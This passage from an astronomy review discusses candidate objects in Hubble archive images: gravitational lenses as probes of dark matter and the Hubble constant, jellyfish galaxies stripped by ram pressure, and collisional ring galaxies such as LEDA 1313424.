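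Other kinds of dark matter would produce different halos. If the particles moved faster early on (warm dark matter), small halos would be rarer and more diffuse. If the particles bounce off one another (self-interacting dark matter), the centre of a halo can eventually collapse to a very high density. A collapsed halo bends light more strongly than a cold dark matter halo of the same mass.

A halo close to a lensed arc slightly changes the path of the light there, which can leave a kink or a gap. Powell, McKean and colleagues (2025), in *A million-solar-mass object detected at cosmological distance using gravitational imaging*, found such a gap in the lens JVAS B1938+666. They used a global network of 19 radio antennas, which resolves details about 25 times finer than Hubble can. The lensed source is a pair of radio-emitting lobes, one of which appears in these images as an arc 0.2 arcseconds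 long and only a few thousandths of an arcsecond wide. According to *An extended and extremely thin gravitational arc* (2025), an earlier image from a similar network had shown that region as disjointed patches.

Powell and colleagues first fitted a smooth model of the lens galaxy and a known clump of about 100 million Suns. This model matched the arc only by putting an artificial break in the source. They then divided the lens into pixels and allowed small corrections to the mass in each one, and a single compact patch of extra mass appeared on the arc. As a check, they modelled the patch as a simple compact object. The fit improved by the equivalent of 26 standard deviations, which makes a chance result practically impossible. The object has a mass of 1.13 ± 0.04 million Suns within 80 parsecs (260 light-years) of its centre, about a hundredth of the previous lowest mass for an object detected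 at such a distance by its gravity alone.

Finding such an object is not surprising if dark matter is cold. Powell and colleagues estimate a 65 percent chance of at least one cold halo with a mass of 1 to 10 million Suns in the small area they could test. Its structure is harder to explain. In *A possible challenge for Cold and Warm Dark Matter*, Vegetti, White and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models of the object. In the best-fitting model, 19 percent of the mass is in a point at the centre and the rest forms a uniform disk with a sharp edge, unlike any known object. A black hole alone and a globular cluster both fit badly. A cold dark matter halo would have to be far more concentrated than simulations predict.

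Vegetti and colleagues suggest that the object could be a halo of self-interacting dark matter whose centre has collapsed into a black hole. It could also be an ultracompact galaxy whose ordinary stars are too faint to show in current images. The sharp edge may also come from a flaw in the model of the main lens. Deeper optical and infrared images could show whether the object contains stars. Until then, it is weak evidence against cold dark matter.

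Quasars with four lensed images allow a test based on many halos at once. A smooth lens model predicts how bright the four images should be relative to one another. A halo near one image can noticeably change that image's brightness while hardly moving it. Single stars in the lens galaxy can do the same, so astronomers used JWST to measure the infrared glow of warm dust around the quasars. The dust covers too large an area for single stars to affect its brightness much.

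Nierenberg, Gilman and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of the minimum cold dark matter halo mass*, used 28 quads to set an upper limit on the mass of the smallest dark matter halos. They found, at odds of 10 to 1, that some halos are at least as light as 160 to 200 million Suns, depending on how many halos the simulations predict. Halos of that mass can still hold stars, so the result does not yet confirm that completely dark halos exist. They expect 200 quads to lower the limit by more than a factor of ten.

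These masses are not directly comparable with that of the object in JVAS B1938+666. For a halo inside a lens galaxy, Nierenberg and colleagues report the mass it had before it fell in, and such a halo has typically lost about 95 percent of that mass since.

Gilman, Nierenberg and colleagues (2026), in *JWST lensed quasar dark matter survey V*, tested for collapsed halos with 29 quads, nearly all from the same sample. Self-interacting dark matter explained the brightnesses better than cold dark matter, by odds of between 8 to 1 and 24 to 1. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, cold dark matter would still have a 4 to 11 percent chance. The result is far from settled. Cold dark matter could also explain the data if the lens galaxies had many more globular clusters than expected and more halos than simulations predict.

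If Vegetti and colleagues' object is a collapsed halo, dark matter particles need a self-interaction strength of roughly 800 square centimetres per gram or more. Observations of galaxy clusters limit it to about 1. The two values are compatible only if the particles scatter much more readily at the low speeds inside small halos than at the high speeds inside clusters.

The new Hubble candidates could help only with heavier clumps. Astronomers used Hubble images to find one such clump in the Jackpot lens, with a mass of about a billion Suns. Finding one in a new candidate would require a bright, detailed arc and a careful lens model based on the original image, not the compressed cutout. Astronomers would also need redshifts to calculate the clump's mass from the distortion.

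### Clusters as natural telescopes

A lens makes a source look larger without changing its brightness per unit area, so more of its light reaches us. For a very small source, the magnification is

μ = 1 / [(1 − κ)² − γ²]

Here κ is the mass along that line of sight, as a fraction of the critical density for strong lensing, and γ measures how much the lens stretches the image in one direction. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the source appears 11 times as bright.

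If γ rises to 0.5, the formula gives infinity. Real sources have a size, so their total magnification is always finite, but smaller ones can reach much higher values. An entire star fits inside the region of extreme magnification, but only a small part of a galaxy does. Treu reports factors of several thousand for compact sources. For comparison, the galaxy behind NGC 6505 appears about 19 times as bright as it would without the lens.

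Clusters are especially useful because they magnify a much larger area of sky than single galaxies do. In deep Hubble or JWST images, a cluster typically produces multiple images of tens of background galaxies, compared with one or two for a single lens galaxy. Powell and colleagues note that astronomers have used clusters to see dwarf galaxies, star clusters and even individual stars at redshifts up to about 10, within 500 million years of the Big Bang. Astronomers also use clusters to look for supernovae. According to Treu, VENUS, a JWST programme that monitors clusters, has already found six lensed supernovae.

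To find a source's true brightness, astronomers divide its observed brightness by the magnification, which they can get only from a model of the cluster. The magnification is least certain for the most magnified objects, because small changes in the model change it greatly. With a convergence κ of 0.5, for example, raising the shear γ from 0.45 to 0.49 raises the magnification from 21 to 101.

Clusters may also pose a problem for dark matter theory. Treu describes a long-running mismatch in which simulated clusters produce fewer strongly lensed images than real ones. Other mass along the line of sight and differences in how astronomers choose the real and simulated clusters explain only part of it. Counting the arcs on the Hubble list would not help, because astronomers often point Hubble at clusters they already expect to be strong lenses.

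The 20 unmatched arcs could still improve models of individual clusters. If a spectrum gives an arc's redshift and astronomers can identify other images of the same galaxy, the cluster model must reproduce all of them. This constraint would make the model's estimates of how much the cluster magnifies other sources behind it more reliable.

### Time delays and the Hubble constant

The Hubble constant, H₀, is the present expansion rate of the universe. A value of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec means galaxies recede 70 kilometres per second faster for every additional megaparsec (3.26 million light-years).

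Lensed quasars offer a way to measure it because the light of each image travels a different distance, and gravity delays it by a different amount. When the quasar flickers, the change appears in one image before another. The delay between them is

Δt = (D_Δt / c) × Δτ, where D_Δt = (1 + z_L) D_L D_S / D_LS

Here z_L is the redshift of the lens, and Δτ comes from the lens model. Once astronomers have measured the delay and modelled the lens, they can calculate D_Δt, a combination of the three distances. All three would be smaller if the universe were expanding faster, so D_Δt is inversely proportional to H₀.

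For the simple isothermal lens, Δτ is 2θ_Eβ, where β is how far the source is off-centre. With the same redshifts and the earlier values of θ_E = 1.1 and β = 0.3 arcseconds, the delay is about 60 days if H₀ is 67.4 and about 55 days if H₀ is 73.5. The outer image changes first. To measure H₀ to 3 percent from this lens alone, astronomers would need to know the delay to better than two days and the lens model just as precisely.

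Measuring the delays takes a long time because quasars usually vary by only 10 to 20 percent over a year, and stars in the lens galaxy cause separate, slower changes in each image. Treu counts only 12 lensed quasars with a delay known to 2 percent or better, after decades of monitoring.

The assumed distribution of mass in the lens is an even more stubborn problem. Take any lens model that fits the image, multiply its surface density κ by a number λ, and add a uniform sheet of mass:

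κ_new = λκ + (1 − λ)

If the source is also a different size, the new model produces exactly the same picture. Nobody knows the source's true size, so astronomers cannot tell from the picture which model is right. But the predicted delay changes by a factor of λ, and so does the value of H₀ that they infer from a measured delay. A 5 percent error in λ gives a 5 percent error in H₀. A modest change in how steeply a galaxy's density falls with radius has nearly the same effect as an infinite sheet of mass, which real galaxies don't contain.

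Astronomers therefore need other evidence, mainly the speeds of stars in the lens galaxy. Treu describes a lens, SDSS J1433+6007, for which this evidence gave a λ of about 1.12 and an H₀ of about 73. The usual mass profile, with λ equal to 1, would have given an H₀ of roughly 65.

The most recent paper, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026), used 11 lensed quasars, with images from Hubble and JWST and stellar speeds from JWST and ground-based telescopes. The team compared the number of galaxies near each line of sight with simulations to estimate the effect of other mass in front of the quasar. They kept H₀ hidden until they had finished the analysis, to avoid steering the answer. Their value for H₀ was 71.1, with an uncertainty of about 3 percent, down from about 5 percent in their 2025 result.

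| Method | H₀ (km/s per megaparsec) |
|---|---|
| Cosmic microwave background (Planck satellite), assuming the standard cosmological model | 67.4 ± 0.5 |
| Delays in 11 lensed quasars | 71.1 (+2.4, −2.3) |
| Local distance ladder, which compares the distances and redshifts of galaxies | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Delay in one supernova lensed by a cluster (SN Encore) | 66.9 (+11.2, −8.1) |

The gap between the Planck and distance-ladder values is called the Hubble tension. If measurement errors do not explain it, the standard model of the universe is wrong or incomplete. The value from lensed quasars is about 1.6 standard deviations above Planck's and about 0.9 below the distance ladder's, so it is closer to the higher value but not enough by itself to show which is right.

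The method is valuable mainly because it shares almost none of the distance ladder's possible errors. Birrer and colleagues combined lensing with distances from natural microwave sources (megamasers) and the ages of globular clusters, without using the distance ladder. The combined result still disagrees with Planck by 2.7 standard deviations. They expect further JWST observations to reduce the uncertainty of the lensing result to 1.5 percent.

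### The five lensed quasars and the other candidates

O'Ryan and Gómez found five lensed quasars in the Hubble archive. All are Einstein crosses, in which four images of the quasar surround the nearer galaxy. The number is given as four in one passage of their paper, but the table and the picture both include five. All five were already known. O'Ryan and Gómez write that they would not expect to find any in Hubble data that are missing from the literature, because astronomers request Hubble's targets and often publish a paper on each new lensed quasar.

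A rough calculation supports this. *Gaia GraL X* (2026) lists 364 confirmed lensed quasars, 80 of them quads. The Hubble images cover at most about a thousandth of the sky, so if they had been pointed at random, we would expect them to include fewer than one of the 364. The five on the list were almost certainly deliberate targets. O'Ryan and Gómez say that fewer than 200 lensed quasars are known, but an earlier version of the *Gaia GraL X* catalogue already had 233 in 2018.

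Astronomers are still finding bright lensed quasars elsewhere. *Persephone's Torch* (2026) describes an exceptionally bright quad in data from SPHEREx, a satellite that surveys the whole sky. Hubble can also help when astronomers point it at promising objects. *Varstrometry for Off-nucleus and Dual Subkiloparsec AGN (VODKA)* (2026) reports three quads in Hubble and JWST images.

In the three lensing classes, only the five quasars have a source known to vary. *Gaia GraL X* includes all published time delays, so matching the quasars' positions with those in the paper would show which of the five already have one.

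The sources of the 86 new lens candidates are probably ordinary galaxies, whose brightness stays the same for far longer than a human lifetime. A supernova in one of these galaxies could let astronomers measure the time delay between its images. A galaxy like ours has one or two supernovae per century, so if all 86 candidates were real, one might occur among their sources every few years. Most would fade within months and go unseen without regular monitoring. Treu lists only one supernova lensed by a single galaxy that astronomers have used to measure H₀.

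A candidate lens with two background galaxies could help astronomers study cosmic expansion without measuring a time delay. The ratio of its two Einstein radii depends on ratios of distances, so H₀ cancels out. The ratio is still sensitive to the amount of matter in the universe and to dark energy, which makes the expansion accelerate. Astronomers would need the redshifts of all three galaxies and a good model of the lens, but they could begin by looking for a second, fainter arc in the original Hubble images.

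## Jellyfish galaxies

Jellyfish galaxies get their name from the long streamers of gas that a cluster's hot gas strips from them. O'Ryan classified 35 objects as jellyfish galaxies, 18 of which had no match in the literature search.

O'Ryan and Gómez saw many galaxies with signs of stripping, such as a long tail with no companion that could have pulled it out. But they counted a galaxy as a jellyfish only if it also lay in a cluster and had a visible bow shock on its leading side.

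An F814W image cannot show a true bow shock, which is a sudden rise in the temperature and density of the cluster gas ahead of a fast-moving galaxy. Measuring one takes sharp X-ray observations, and even those often fail, as Ignesti, Loi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The supersonic nature of jellyfish galaxies*. O'Ryan probably saw a bright, curved edge where the galaxy's own gas had piled up and was forming stars, which is still good evidence of stripping.

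### How a cluster strips a galaxy

A galaxy moving through cluster gas meets a headwind, as a cyclist does in still air. The pressure of this wind, called ram pressure, is ρv², where ρ is the density of the cluster gas and v is the galaxy's speed relative to it. In 1972, James Gunn and Richard Gott compared this pressure with the gravity that holds gas in a galaxy's disk. By their rule, the disk loses gas wherever

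ρv² > 2πGΣ_starsΣ_gas

Here Σ_stars and Σ_gas are the masses of stars and gas per unit area of the disk.

If the cluster gas has a density of 2 × 10⁻²⁷ grams per cubic centimetre, or about one hydrogen atom per litre, a galaxy crossing it at 1,000 kilometres per second (10⁸ centimetres per second) experiences a pressure of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ dynes per square centimetre. That is about 50 million billion times lower than air pressure at sea level, but it roughly equals the gravitational force per unit area that holds gas in the disk where there are 100 solar masses of stars and 10 of gas per square parsec.

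Farther out, both surface densities fall, so the galaxy's hold on its gas weakens quickly. Where there are only 20 solar masses of stars and 5 of gas per square parsec, the hold is a tenth as strong, and the wind removes the gas. The stars stay because they are far too compact for the wind to move. The galaxy loses its gas from the outside in, over roughly 100 million to a billion years.

Ignesti and colleagues estimated the ram pressure on 17 real jellyfish galaxies. A spectrum shows only how fast a galaxy is moving along our line of sight, so they simulated many possible orbits and kept those that matched each galaxy's position and measured speed. Their estimates range from about 0.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹¹ dynes per square centimetre, some below and some above the value in the example.

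Speed matters more than density in the formula, because doubling the speed quadruples the pressure. The most dramatic tails therefore belong to galaxies falling almost straight towards the cluster centre for the first time. *The phase-space of tailed radio galaxies in massive clusters* (2025) cites supporting evidence from surveys with LOFAR, a European network of low-frequency radio antennas, which found that most jellyfish tails point away from the cluster centre.

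The cluster gas can also be moving. *The longest known tails of ram-pressure-stripped star-forming galaxies* (2025) attributes the tails of three galaxies in the cluster Abell 1367 to a shock wave in the gas. The tails point within 40 degrees of one another, mostly in the direction the shock is travelling.

### Confirming a jellyfish

Gravity pulls on both stars and gas, so a tidal tail contains old stars from the disk. Ram pressure moves only gas, so any stars in a stripped tail formed there after the gas left the galaxy and are young and blue. Astronomers therefore confirm a jellyfish galaxy by looking for a one-sided tail of gas with no matching tail of old stars.

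Astronomers can detect the gas by the red light of hydrogen, by radio waves or by X-rays. The radio waves come from fast electrons that the wind has swept out of the disk along with the gas. Bent jets from black holes in elliptical galaxies can look similar to these radio tails. *MeerKAT L-band observations of the Ophiuchus galaxy cluster* (2025) describes six jellyfish in a cluster that also contains elliptical galaxies with bent jets. The jellyfish tails are fainter and usually only a few tens of kiloparsecs long (a kiloparsec is about 3,300 light-years).

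Stripping, a collision or an outflow from the galaxy can all put gas outside the disk. The best test for stripping is to compare how the gas and stars move. The GASP survey did this for galaxies at redshifts of 0.04 to 0.07, using MUSE, a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope in Chile that takes a spectrum at every point in its image. *The MUSE view of ram pressure stripped galaxies in clusters* (Poggianti, Vulcani and colleagues, 2025) counts a galaxy as stripped if hydrogen gas extends mainly to one side while the stars in the disk still rotate normally. Disordered stellar motions suggest a merger or a strong tidal encounter, though ram pressure and tides can both act on the same galaxy.

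Checking that the galaxy belongs to the cluster requires a redshift. A speed difference of 2,000 kilometres per second would rule out most merging pairs, but it is plausible for a galaxy falling into a massive cluster.

### How far to trust an image

The GASP results are encouraging for the Hubble candidates because Poggianti and colleagues confirmed stripping in 57 of 64 galaxies (89 percent) that had looked stripped in images. Of the other seven, three were mergers, two were probably interacting with a neighbour, one was a chance alignment and one remained uncertain.

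Requiring a cluster was sensible, because the same method works badly outside clusters. *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier GASP result that about 70 percent of apparently stripped galaxies outside clusters owed their shapes to something other than stripping. However, O'Ryan and Gómez do not say how they established that each of the 35 galaxies lay in a cluster, and a galaxy far in front of or behind a cluster can appear to be inside it.

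Requiring a bow shock probably excluded many real jellyfish galaxies. Some GASP galaxies with only faint signs of stripping in images had prominent gas tails. Poggianti and colleagues also observed four star-forming spirals that had looked undisturbed, and three were losing gas. O'Ryan put many distorted cluster galaxies without a bow shock in the odd class, so some of the 164 objects in that class may be jellyfish galaxies.

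Other image searches have included less certain candidates to obtain larger samples. Bellhouse and colleagues asked volunteers to classify 49,703 galaxies in and around 79 nearby clusters and groups. The volunteers' votes yielded 6,739 candidates, 6,621 of them new. In one cluster that experts had also classified, the experts agreed with 63 percent of the volunteers' jellyfish identifications, and the volunteers found 57 percent of the jellyfish the experts had identified. The volunteers recognised disturbed galaxies well but had trouble telling whether the cause was stripping or a merger, even with colour images.

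### How stripping changes star formation

Losing gas eventually stops star formation, but the wind also compresses the gas that remains. *The interplay between Active Galactic Nuclei and Ram-pressure stripping* (2025) cites a comparison of 42 stripped GASP galaxies with 32 undisturbed ones. At the same stellar mass, the stripped galaxies formed stars about 60 percent faster on average. According to *Stellar Bars in Jellyfish Galaxies* (2025), galaxies with a central bar often show this faster star formation in their centres, perhaps because the bar and the wind together drive gas inward.

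The true average increase may be smaller because GASP chose its candidates from blue images. Young stars stand out in these images, so the survey was more likely to include galaxies with a burst of star formation. Poggianti and colleagues note that galaxies with long tails of cold hydrogen do not always have many young stars in them.

GASP also shows how star formation shuts down. In four galaxies, gas remains only in the centre. Poggianti and colleagues reconstructed when the stars in one of them, JO23, formed. Between 570 million and 20 million years ago, stars were forming over a wider area and along a tail, but now they form only near the centre.

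*JWST Reveals a Likely Jellyfish Galaxy at z = 1.156* (Roberts, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that ram pressure is unlikely to strip most of a galaxy's molecular gas, the dense, cold gas that forms stars, even in massive clusters. A cluster also cuts off the supply of fresh gas, so the galaxy gradually uses up what it has. In this account, star formation declines slowly at first, then quickly once the galaxy reaches the dense gas near the cluster centre, and the galaxy uses up whatever gas is left.

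### Stars in the tails

Hubble images of four GASP jellyfish galaxies show star-forming clumps about 70 to 500 parsecs across in both the disks and the tails, according to *Molecular gas and star formation in GASP jellyfish galaxies* (2026). Star formation in the tails is surprising because the cluster gas, at 10 to 100 million degrees, should evaporate the much colder stripped gas within 10 to 100 million years, before stripping has finished.

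Ignesti and colleagues propose that a galaxy's supersonic motion protects its tail. The resulting shock compresses the stripped gas, which helps it cool, and strengthens the magnetic field that the galaxy gathers around itself from the cluster. That field can shield the tail from the surrounding heat.

They tested the idea on JO147, which has few young stars in its tail. They estimated its speed from how its radio tail fades with distance, and got 1,013 to 1,278 kilometres per second, or 1.3 to 1.6 times the local speed of sound, so its shock should be weak. Across the 17 galaxies, the amount of star formation in the tail correlated moderately with this speed ratio (a rank correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect) and weakly with ram pressure (0.2).

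They conclude that supersonic motion is necessary for stars to form in the tails, but they cannot show this with their sample. All 17 galaxies had star-forming tails and estimated speeds that were supersonic, so there were no slower galaxies for comparison. The speed ratio is also easier to estimate than the ram pressure, which may explain part of the difference between the correlations.

*Early Results from the Coma Legacy IFU Survey (CLIFS)* (2026) reports that shock-heated gas produces most of the light from the tails of five jellyfish galaxies in the Coma cluster. A glowing tail may therefore contain few new stars, and treating all the hydrogen light from these five tails as a sign of star formation would overstate how many stars are forming in them.

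### Whether stripping feeds black holes

If the wind drives gas inward, it could also feed the central black hole. *The interplay between Active Galactic Nuclei and Ram-pressure stripping* reports active nuclei in about 46 percent of galaxies in the GASP sample and 28 percent of galaxies outside clusters. Within the stripped sample, the share was 56 percent for jellyfish and 33 percent for galaxies at earlier or later stages of stripping. But the same paper cites a study of another cluster system, A901/2, in which only 5 of 70 jellyfish appeared to have an active nucleus.

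Mass could explain part of the disagreement. Active nuclei are more common in massive jellyfish, and the median mass of the GASP jellyfish is about five times that of the survey's less severely stripped galaxies. The A901/2 sample included galaxies with masses as low as a billion Suns. In *Jellyfish galaxies with the IllustrisTNG simulations* (2025), simulated jellyfish are more likely to have an active nucleus than unstripped galaxies, though the difference shrinks at lower masses. A link between stripping and active nuclei is plausible for massive galaxies, but the evidence does not show that stripping generally feeds black holes.

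### Jellyfish in the early universe

Stripping should be harder to find early in cosmic history, when clusters were still forming and had less hot gas. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was probably no unquestionable example beyond a redshift of 1. Their candidate, at a redshift of 1.156, has a symmetric disk with four blue knots on one side, surrounded by a tail of glowing gas. The knots are bluer than any part of the disk, so they are unlikely to be old stars that tidal forces pulled out of it. The nearest known companion is about 245,000 light-years away, but an earlier encounter is still possible.

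Roberts and colleagues found this galaxy in JWST images of the COSMOS field, but they also used an existing Hubble F814W image. The galaxy was therefore probably among the 99.6 million cutouts, and comparing its position with the catalogue would show whether AnomalyMatch ranked it highly.

Two papers from 2026 describe jellyfish galaxies from much earlier times than the previous record holder. *A Post-starburst Galaxy Undergoing Ram-pressure Stripping at Redshift 3.06* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a galaxy in a small group about 2 billion years after the Big Bang. Its tail appears in JWST filters that capture light from hydrogen and oxygen gas, but not in neighbouring filters that show mainly starlight. The stars look undisturbed, and star formation has recently stopped. A foreground cluster magnifies the galaxy about four times, which helped reveal a tail only 16,000 light-years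 long.

*An extreme ram-pressure stripping event in a protocluster at redshift 4.3* (Zhou, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from 1.4 billion years after the Big Bang. It combines JWST images with observations from ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. More than half of the galaxy's cold gas lies outside its main body, and the gas is brightest 20,000 light-years from the centre of the stars. In nearby jellyfish galaxies, the typical offset for ionized gas is about 3,300 light-years.

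The tidal explanation is harder to dismiss for this galaxy, because about a fifth of the system's stars are in the tail. At the tail's present rate of star formation, these stars would have taken about 300 million years to form. Zhou and colleagues do not rule out a past encounter, but they favour ram pressure because the tail is bluer than the main body, hot gas surrounds the galaxy and the cold gas shows little sign of the disturbance a merger usually causes.

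These examples suggest that stripping could begin early, but they are too few to show how common it was.

### Why the search found only 35

O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that they may have missed jellyfish because faint features such as tails show up poorly in their cutouts. The F814W filter makes the problem worse for nearby galaxies, because their young stars shine mostly in blue and ultraviolet light. A galaxy must be at a redshift of about 0.85 for the filter to record the blue light that GASP used to choose its candidates.

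The cutouts were also too small to fit many nearby jellyfish. At the distances of the GASP clusters, a 7.5-arcsecond cutout spans about 17,000 to 32,000 light-years, less than the width of a large spiral. JO147's radio tail is about 200,000 light-years long. Bellhouse and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each image to its galaxy and giving volunteers a second view 2.5 times as wide.

More distant galaxies fit better inside a cutout, but their tails are harder to see. A tail's brightness per unit area falls as (1 + z)⁴, so the same tail is about four times fainter at a redshift of 0.5 than at 0.05, before allowing for the change in the colour of its light.

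O'Ryan and Gómez write that samples of jellyfish galaxies rarely exceed 200, but their 18 new candidates are a small addition now that the volunteers' catalogue exists. The 18 could still be valuable if they are farther away than the galaxies in that catalogue, whose clusters all have redshifts below 0.06. Earlier Hubble searches found candidates at redshifts of 0.2 to 0.9. O'Ryan and Gómez give no redshifts for the 18, so the best first step would be to measure them. The measurements would test whether each galaxy belongs to its cluster and identify the distant ones most worth observing with a spectrograph like MUSE.

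## Ring galaxies

O'Ryan classified 14 objects from the Hubble list as ring galaxies. Twelve are ordinary ring galaxies, and seven of these had no match in the literature search. The other two are collisional ring galaxies, in which another galaxy has probably passed through the disk. Neither had a match. ESA/Hubble released a picture of one with the January 2026 announcement.

O'Ryan and Gómez define an ordinary ring galaxy as one with a large gap in its disk and a ring around the outside. They expect a collisional ring to be far more luminous, with a disrupted disk and sometimes a bent ring. They also looked for a second galaxy nearby. There was no published work on the two possible collisional rings, so O'Ryan compared their shapes with those of known examples. Both remain candidates because O'Ryan could not judge their luminosity without knowing their distances.

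### How rings form

Many rings form without a collision. In a barred galaxy, the bar turns at a steady rate, while stars and gas take longer to orbit the farther out they are. At certain distances, called resonances, the orbits stay in step with the bar, which pulls on the gas at the same points each time round. These pulls gather the gas into a ring, where it forms stars. A resonance ring does not travel outwards, so it can last much longer than a collisional one.

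A galaxy can also capture gas from a neighbour or from the space around it. The gas may settle into a ring separate from the disk, and if it arrives at a steep angle, the ring can pass over the galaxy's poles. The 12 ordinary rings could include both kinds, because the definition doesn't depend on how a ring formed.

A collisional ring forms when a compact galaxy, the intruder, passes through a larger galaxy's disk near the centre and almost at right angles to it. Sikivie and Zhao (2025), in *The nine rings of the galaxy LEDA 1313424*, summarise the standard theory. As the intruder crosses the disk, its gravity gives the stars there an inward speed of roughly

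Δv = 2w² / u

Here w is the intruder's own rotation speed, which reflects its mass, and u is the speed at which it passes through. If w is 100 kilometres per second and u is 500, the stars start moving inwards at about 40 kilometres per second. A faster intruder has less effect because it is gone sooner.

Each star then falls inwards, swings back out past its starting distance and repeats the cycle. If the disk rotates at the same speed V everywhere, one cycle for a star at distance r takes

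P = √2 πr / V

In a galaxy that rotates at 220 kilometres per second, like the Milky Way, a cycle takes about 100 million years at 5 kiloparsecs from the centre and 200 million at 10 kiloparsecs (33,000 light-years).

After 100 million years, a star that began at 10 kiloparsecs has fallen inward and returned to its starting distance. Stars that began slightly closer to the centre have already moved out past their starting distances, while those that began slightly farther out have not yet returned to theirs, so the stars crowd into a ring near 10 kiloparsecs. Gas piles up there too, and the compression triggers star formation. Later, the same thing happens to stars farther out, so the ring expands even though each star stays fairly close to its original orbit.

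### Dating a collision

The simplest estimate of a ring's age is its radius divided by its expansion speed. One kilometre per second is about 1 parsec per million years, so a ring with a radius of 10 kiloparsecs and an expansion speed of 100 kilometres per second is about 100 million years old.

The galaxies Arp 143 and VII Zw 466 show how much a ring's estimated age depends on its expansion speed. Their rings are nearly the same size, with radii of about 10 and 11 kiloparsecs. *Integral Field Spectroscopy of Collisional Ring Galaxies I* (Chow-Martínez, Robleto-Orús and colleagues, 2026) estimates expansion speeds of 33 ± 10 and 108 ± 26 kilometres per second, which give ages of about 300 million and 100 million years.

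A ring's expansion speed is often hard to measure, partly because spectra measure the motion of the gas in the ring, while the ring is a wave that can move at a different speed. For the Cartwheel, the best-known collisional ring, Chow-Martínez and colleagues cite observed speeds of 13 to 30 kilometres per second, but a simulation gave about 140. *SN 2025adpq* (2026), which describes a supernova in a collisional ring, notes that rings slow down as they expand, so dividing the radius by the present speed would overestimate the time since the collision.

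Astronomers can also date a collision from the intruder's journey. If it left at right angles to the disk and at a steady speed, the time since the collision is

t = s / (v tan i)

Here s is its separation on the sky from the ring galaxy, v is the difference in their speeds along our line of sight, and i is the disk's tilt from face-on.

*WALLABY pilot survey* (2026) applies a simpler version to the nearby system ESO 179-013. The intruder is 3.9 kiloparsecs from the ring galaxy on the sky, and their speeds differ by about 100 kilometres per second. Dividing the distance by the speed difference gives 38 million years, which the paper treats as a lower limit. This calculation ignores the disk's tilt. For a tilt of 60 degrees, the formula above gives only 22 million years.

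### Testing the two Hubble candidates

Four kinds of evidence would support a collisional origin, but one F814W image can provide only some of them.

| Evidence | What one F814W image shows | What else astronomers need |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder nearby | Possible companions | Redshifts of the ring and the companion |
| An off-centre nucleus | The offset, if the nucleus is visible | A check that the bright spot is the nucleus |
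| Young stars in the ring | Bright clumps, but not their ages | Images through other filters, or spectra |
| Expansion | Nothing | Spectra from different parts of the ring |

The intruder may have left the 7.5-arcsecond cutout, so the full Hubble image is worth checking. But if the ring is face-on, the intruder will have moved mostly along our line of sight and may still appear close to the ring. Face-on rings are the easiest to recognise but the hardest to test for expansion, because they expand almost entirely across our line of sight.

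An off-centre nucleus is useful evidence of a collision because a bar's resonance ring is normally centred on the nucleus. A collision can also leave the nucleus in the centre if the intruder passes straight through the middle.

An expanding wave should leave young blue stars in the ring and redder stars inside it, but ordinary disks are often redder in the middle too, so colour can help but is not conclusive. Chow-Martínez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which at least 9 of 15 candidates had colours that fit this pattern, though the colour differences found in ordinary disks contributed substantially.

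Spectra can separate the wave's effect from the disk's older stars. Chow-Martínez and colleagues used them to test three galaxies from that study. In Arp 143 and VII Zw 466, the youngest stars were younger towards the ring, as expected. In NGC 2793, the stars were older farther out, and the team concluded it was probably an ordinary dwarf galaxy. Three galaxies are too few to estimate an error rate, but NGC 2793 suggests that a galaxy can look like a collisional ring without being one.

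The first step for the two Hubble objects should be measuring the redshifts of each ring and any possible intruder, which would also help rule out an Einstein ring. If the redshifts match, spectra across the disk could test for expansion and an age pattern.

### What a collision reveals about a disk

A direct hit through the centre of a disk galaxy is much easier to reconstruct than most galaxy collisions, in which the galaxies approach at an angle and pass each other more than once. It disturbs the whole disk at almost the same time, and astronomers can predict from theory where the resulting rings should be afterwards. The rings' speed depends on how fast the disk rotates, and therefore on its mass, including dark matter. Such a collision is close to a controlled experiment, although astronomers cannot observe the disk as it was beforehand.

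The wave also compresses gas at different distances at different times, so astronomers can use the stars it leaves behind to study how compression triggers star formation. In a pure wave, new stars would stay near where they formed, with the oldest closest to the centre. But in detailed simulations of the Cartwheel, the wave drags new stars outwards before they fall back, so the ring contains stars of many ages.

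Observations support a mixture of the two. Chow-Martínez and colleagues cite ultraviolet images showing that the Cartwheel's ring contains stars formed over the past 150 million years, while the stars behind it still show the expected age pattern. In the galaxies they studied, they found that the wave had carried along stars older than the collision. The age of the stars in a ring therefore does not reliably indicate when the wave reached that distance.

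### The nine rings of LEDA 1313424

A collision can produce more than one ring because the stars keep oscillating. The theory gives the radius of ring number n after time t as

r = √2 Vt / [(2n − 1)π]

The first ring should therefore be three times as large as the second, the second 1.67 times as large as the third, and the third 1.4 times as large as the fourth.

Before 2025, astronomers had found no collisional ring galaxy with more than three rings. In *The Bullseye*, Pasha, van Dokkum and colleagues (2025) found nine in LEDA 1313424, a galaxy at redshift 0.039. Its two bright blue rings have radii in a ratio of almost exactly 1.4, so the team identified them as the third and fourth. The other rings mostly fit the predicted pattern, including a very faint second ring about 12 percent larger than expected. The first ring would be about three times as far out and has probably faded from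 view.

Pasha and colleagues identified a small blue galaxy nearby as the intruder, because the speeds in a trail of gas between the two galaxies span the whole range from one to the other. They date the collision to 56 million years ago, but this seems to be a mistake, because they divide only the line-of-sight part of the intruder's distance, 40.6 kiloparsecs, by its full speed, 705 kilometres per second. Their measurements and the formula above give about 76 million years.

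Either date is hard to reconcile with the outermost visible ring, whose radius is about 70 kiloparsecs. Sikivie and Zhao calculate that the ring would have had to expand at about 1,220 kilometres per second, while the theory predicts 55. If the collision happened 76 million years ago, the required speed is still about 900. An earlier collision would not help either, because simulated rings fade within 100 to 200 million years. The theory also assumes a very fast intruder, which this one was not, and predicts that the inner rings blur together.

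Sikivie and Zhao propose that rings of dark matter shaped the visible ones. This would require dark matter to consist of axions, hypothetical light particles, in a shared quantum state, and they acknowledge the idea is speculative. Their explanation also fits the ring sizes less well than the collision theory. Their objection to the date is much stronger than their alternative. Measuring how fast the rings are moving could help distinguish the two explanations, because the dark matter rings would expand at only a few kilometres per second.

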